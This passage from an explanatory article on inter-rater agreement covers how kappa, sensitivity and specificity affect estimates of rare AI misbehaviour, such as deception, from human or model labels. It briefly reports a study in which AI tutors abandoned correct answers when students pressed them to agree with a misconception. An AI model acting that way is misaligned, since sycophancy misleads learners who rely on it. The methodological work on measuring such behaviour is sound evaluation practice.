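The raters' raw agreement is 99.92%. Even a specificity of 99% would add 999 false flags and make deception look eleven times as common as it is.

If 10% of conversations contained deception, the same 20% margin would require a kappa of 0.64 but a raw agreement of only 92%. A kappa target is therefore easier to reuse when prevalence changes.

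Still, a kappa of 0.67 doesn't guarantee that the estimate is within 20%. Reviewers who catch every case, but whose flags are right only 67% of the time, also have a kappa of 0.67, and their flag rate is 50% too high. Reviewers who catch 67% of cases and never flag a harmless conversation have the same kappa and a flag rate that is a third too low. More generally, the true rate of a rare behavior lies between these limits:

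kappa × flag rate ≤ true rate ≤ flag rate / kappa

In the rare-behavior example, these limits give the 0.5% to 4.5% range found earlier. A team would need a kappa of about 0.83 to be sure that the flag rate is at most 20% too high.

A low kappa can also accompany an accurate estimate. If reviewers miss half of the real cases and half of their flags are false, the errors cancel and the flag rate equals the true rate, even though kappa is 0.25. But the team can't tell from the agreement table that this has happened.

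If a team knows its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the flag rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews this correction and notes that it occasionally gives a negative estimate. This can easily happen with a rare behavior. With a flag rate of 1.09%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.1%. If the specificity were 98.9%, the estimate would be −0.01%, and if it were 99.1%, 0.21%. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 conversations already known to be harmless.

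Walter and Irwig also explain how to estimate accuracy without an answer key by using three reviewers. A table of two reviewers' labels gives three independent numbers, too few to solve for the five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. A third reviewer raises both counts to seven, so a computer can solve for all the unknowns if the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

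In their example, three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. Kappas between pairs of radiologists, calculated from the published counts, were 0.41 to 0.59. By the model's estimates, the radiologists caught 64% to 76% of real cases and had specificities of 96.5% to 99%. The estimated prevalence was 5.4%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The estimate would be even less certain, relative to its size, for a much rarer condition.

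The results also fit another explanation, in which two of the radiologists shared some mistakes. Three reviewers provide just enough numbers to solve for the unknowns, with none left over to test whether mistakes are independent. A fourth reviewer would add enough data to test the model.

### Comparing two models

False flags harm a comparison of two models much more than missed cases do. As calculated earlier, if the true rate of misbehavior doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the rate flagged by reviewers with a specificity of 99% rises by only 8%, from about 1.09% to 1.18%.

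The apparent increase is roughly the true increase multiplied by the precision of the flags on the better model. Here, that precision is 8%, so a true increase of 100% looks like 8%. If the reviewers' precision were 75%, the same increase would look like 75%.

Missed cases distort a comparison between two models less than false flags do, as long as reviewers miss the same share on both. Suppose one model misbehaves twice as often as the other. If reviewers catch only a third of the cases but never flag a harmless conversation, their kappa is about 0.33, and they still flag the worse model twice as often. If they catch every case but two thirds of their flags on the better model are wrong, kappa on that model is also about 0.33, but they flag the worse model only a third more often.

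Unreliable labels also require larger samples. With perfect labels, a team would need about 23,500 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between misbehavior rates of 0.1% and 0.2% at the 5% significance level. With the reviewers whose specificity is 99%, it would need about 222,000 per model.

These calculations assume that reviewers are equally accurate on both models. Thompson and Walter link kappa to the distortion of comparisons only when errors are the same in both groups, and they caution that measurement quality can vary. Suppose both models deceive users in 0.1% of conversations, but one writes more role-play, so specificity is 98.9% on its conversations and 99% on the other's. The flag rates would be about 1.19% and 1.09%. A real doubling of the deception rate would produce no larger a gap, and a single kappa pooled across both models would not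 reveal the cause.

The team should therefore measure agreement separately for each model, have the same people label both models' conversations, and hide which model wrote each one. Someone should also check a sample of the flagged conversations from each model, since reviewers who make the same mistake about role-play will still agree with each other.

### Finding incidents for closer review

Some teams use flags only to decide which conversations to investigate. If a more careful second stage checks every flag, false flags take up time but don't end up in the results, so these teams can tolerate much lower agreement.

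At a prevalence of 0.1%, two reviewers who each have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity have a kappa of 0.07, which is unacceptable by every convention. The table shows what they would send to the second stage from 100,000 conversations, 100 of which are real cases.

| Conversations sent on | Number to check | Real cases included | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that either reviewer flags | 2,087 | 99 | 1 |
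| Those that one particular reviewer flags | 1,089 | 90 | 10 |
| Those that both reviewers flag | 91 | 81 | 19 |

If the second stage checks everything that either reviewer flags, it covers about 2% of the conversations and finds 99% of the cases. Checking only what both reviewers flag cuts the work by more than 95% but misses 19 cases.

A low kappa is more serious if it comes from missed cases. Two reviewers who each catch a third of cases and never flag a harmless conversation together catch only 56%, and the rest never reach the second stage.

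The second stage can help to estimate how many cases both reviewers missed. Once it has removed the false flags, two reviewers provide enough data, and Walter and Irwig include a method for this situation in their review. Suppose that investigators check the 25 flagged conversations in the rare-behavior example. They confirm all five shared flags and four of the ten that each reviewer flagged alone. Each reviewer has then found 9 real cases, 5 of them in common. The second reviewer found 5 of the first reviewer's 9 cases, which suggests a sensitivity of 5/9. If the second reviewer's 9 cases are 5/9 of the total, then

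total cases ≈ 9 × 9 / 5 = 16

The team has confirmed 13 cases, so the reviewers probably missed about three. If both reviewers tend to miss the same subtle cases, the real number missed is higher.

### Training and testing a classifier

Mistakes in the labels limit what a classifier's score can show. In the rare-behavior example, a classifier that is right about every conversation would still disagree with each reviewer's mistakes. Scored against one reviewer, it would have an F1 of about 0.50 if that reviewer catches nearly every case but has a precision of 33%. If the reviewer's sensitivity and precision are both 58%, its F1 would be 0.58. A classifier that scored 0.80 in either case would have to be reproducing some of the reviewer's mistakes.

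With a kappa of 0.80, a perfect classifier's F1 would be about 0.89. A team that wants to tell a very good classifier from a perfect one therefore needs either close agreement between reviewers or more thoroughly checked test labels.

The effect of labeling mistakes on training depends more on the kind of mistake than on the level of agreement. Reidsma and Carletta created 3,000 artificial items with known labels, then added mistakes to produce 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items from each version and tested it on the other 1,000. When the mistakes were random, the network was usually more accurate than its test score suggested, because the test labels contained mistakes that it hadn't learned.

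When the simulated reviewer overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test score was too high. This happened only at kappas below about 0.55 when the data predicted the true label very strongly, but it could happen even above 0.80 when they predicted it weakly. Reviewers of AI conversations could easily overuse a label in the same way, for example by flagging every role-play as deception.

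The simulation's five labels were almost equally common, so its reassuring result about random mistakes may not hold for a rare behavior. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a specificity of 99%, about 92% of the training examples labeled positive would actually be negative.

In *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023) simulated a label that applied to 20% of documents. They concluded that an alpha of at least 0.80 is desirable before training a classifier, but they also found that systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If all the reviewers make the same mistake, both their agreement and the classifier's test score can stay high, because the same people usually label the training and test data.

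They also compared ways of choosing the training labels. Using one reviewer per document or a majority vote worked best. Keeping only the documents everyone agreed on removes the difficult ones, so the classifier never learns from them. In the rare-behavior example, doing this would also remove 20 of the 25 conversations that anyone flagged.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in the disagreements by testing whether the reviewers' labels are correlated on the disputed items. This can't work for a yes-or-no label, because when two reviewers disagree, one reviewer's label determines the other's. A team can instead count how many of the disputed flags came from each reviewer and read the disputed conversations to see what they have in common.

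Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement poorly predicts how well a classifier will learn. They still consider it necessary because it tests whether different people can observe what the labeling instructions describe. A classifier can learn to reproduce labels that don't mean much.

### What more reviewers add

A team that can't get two reviewers to agree more closely can hire more of them. The Spearman-Brown formula, mentioned earlier, shows how much this helps if the team averages the labels of k reviewers, recording the share who flagged each conversation:

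reliability of the average = k × kappa / (1 + (k − 1) × kappa)

If a single reviewer's kappa is 0.32, the average of three reviewers' labels has a reliability of 0.96 / 1.64 = 0.59, and the average of five has 0.70. Reaching 0.80 would take nine reviewers.

Most teams combine the labels into a single verdict instead of keeping the average, and the best way to combine them depends on which mistakes the reviewers make. The table shows three of the earlier combinations that produce a kappa of 0.32 at a flag rate of 1.5%. The last two columns give the kappa between the verdicts of two separate panels of three reviewers.

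| Each reviewer's sensitivity | Each reviewer's precision | Majority vote | Positive if anyone flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33% | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 66% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 33% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

A majority vote removes nearly all false flags, because two reviewers seldom make the same random mistake. But it also discards correct flags that only one reviewer gave, so if the problem is missed cases, it makes the labels worse than a single reviewer's. A team that doesn't know whether its problem is false flags or missed cases should keep the number of flags for each conversation and have someone check a sample of the conversations with only one flag.

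Adding reviewers helps much less when they share mistakes. In the simulation by Oschatz and colleagues, reviewers' biases could cancel out only if the biases were unrelated. If every reviewer mistakes role-play for deception, a larger panel will make the same mistake more consistently, and its labels will appear highly reliable.

### Checking the agreements as well as the disagreements

Teams often have someone settle the disputed labels and accept the rest, but a study of AI tutors shows that this can miss a lot. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would abandon a correction when a student pressed them to agree with a misconception. The same two models then judged the responses.

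The judges agreed on 88% of 4,529 responses, but GPT-5.2 flagged 120 as sycophantic while Claude flagged 634. If nearly all the disagreements were about whether a response was sycophantic at all, kappa would be about 0.26. The researchers reviewed all 530 disagreements and judged 520 of those responses sycophantic.

The researchers also audited 100 randomly chosen cases on which the judges had agreed. Two were unusable, and in 10 of the other 98 the researchers found sycophancy that both judges had missed. If the same share of the remaining agreements were wrong, both judges would have missed about 400 sycophantic responses. The sycophancy rate would then be about 23% instead of the published 14%, although with only 98 audited cases it could be from 19% to 30%.

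The researchers' verdicts may contain mistakes too. They settled the disputed cases by discussion, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed independently. But the audit shows that agreement between the judges was weak evidence that a response was acceptable.

Reviewing only the disagreements also makes agreement look better than it is. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) studied a simpler label, whether a model's raw output contained an attempt to use a software tool. One person and an automatic classifier labeled 98 outputs and agreed on 86.7%, with a kappa of 0.71. The person then rechecked the 13 disputed outputs, with the relevant passage picked out, and changed 10 labels to match the classifier, which raised kappa to 0.94.

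Wang and Sang refuse to treat the higher figure as evidence of reliability, because the person reconsidered only the disagreements, so agreement could only rise. Some of the changes probably did correct mistakes, since in 11 outputs the person had stopped reading at a block of code before the tool call. But the rise in kappa doesn't show this. If the two reviewers in the rare-behavior example settled all 20 disputes by coin toss, their kappa would rise from 0.32 to 1. Krippendorff also warns that agreement is deceptively high when reviewers settle their uncertainties by consensus.

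Wang and Sang then had a second person label the same 98 outputs without seeing any earlier labels. The two labelers' kappa was 0.97 on the 62 outputs that both had seen in identical form. The classifier's kappa was 0.87 against labels that a third party had adjudicated, compared with 0.94 in the one-sided review.
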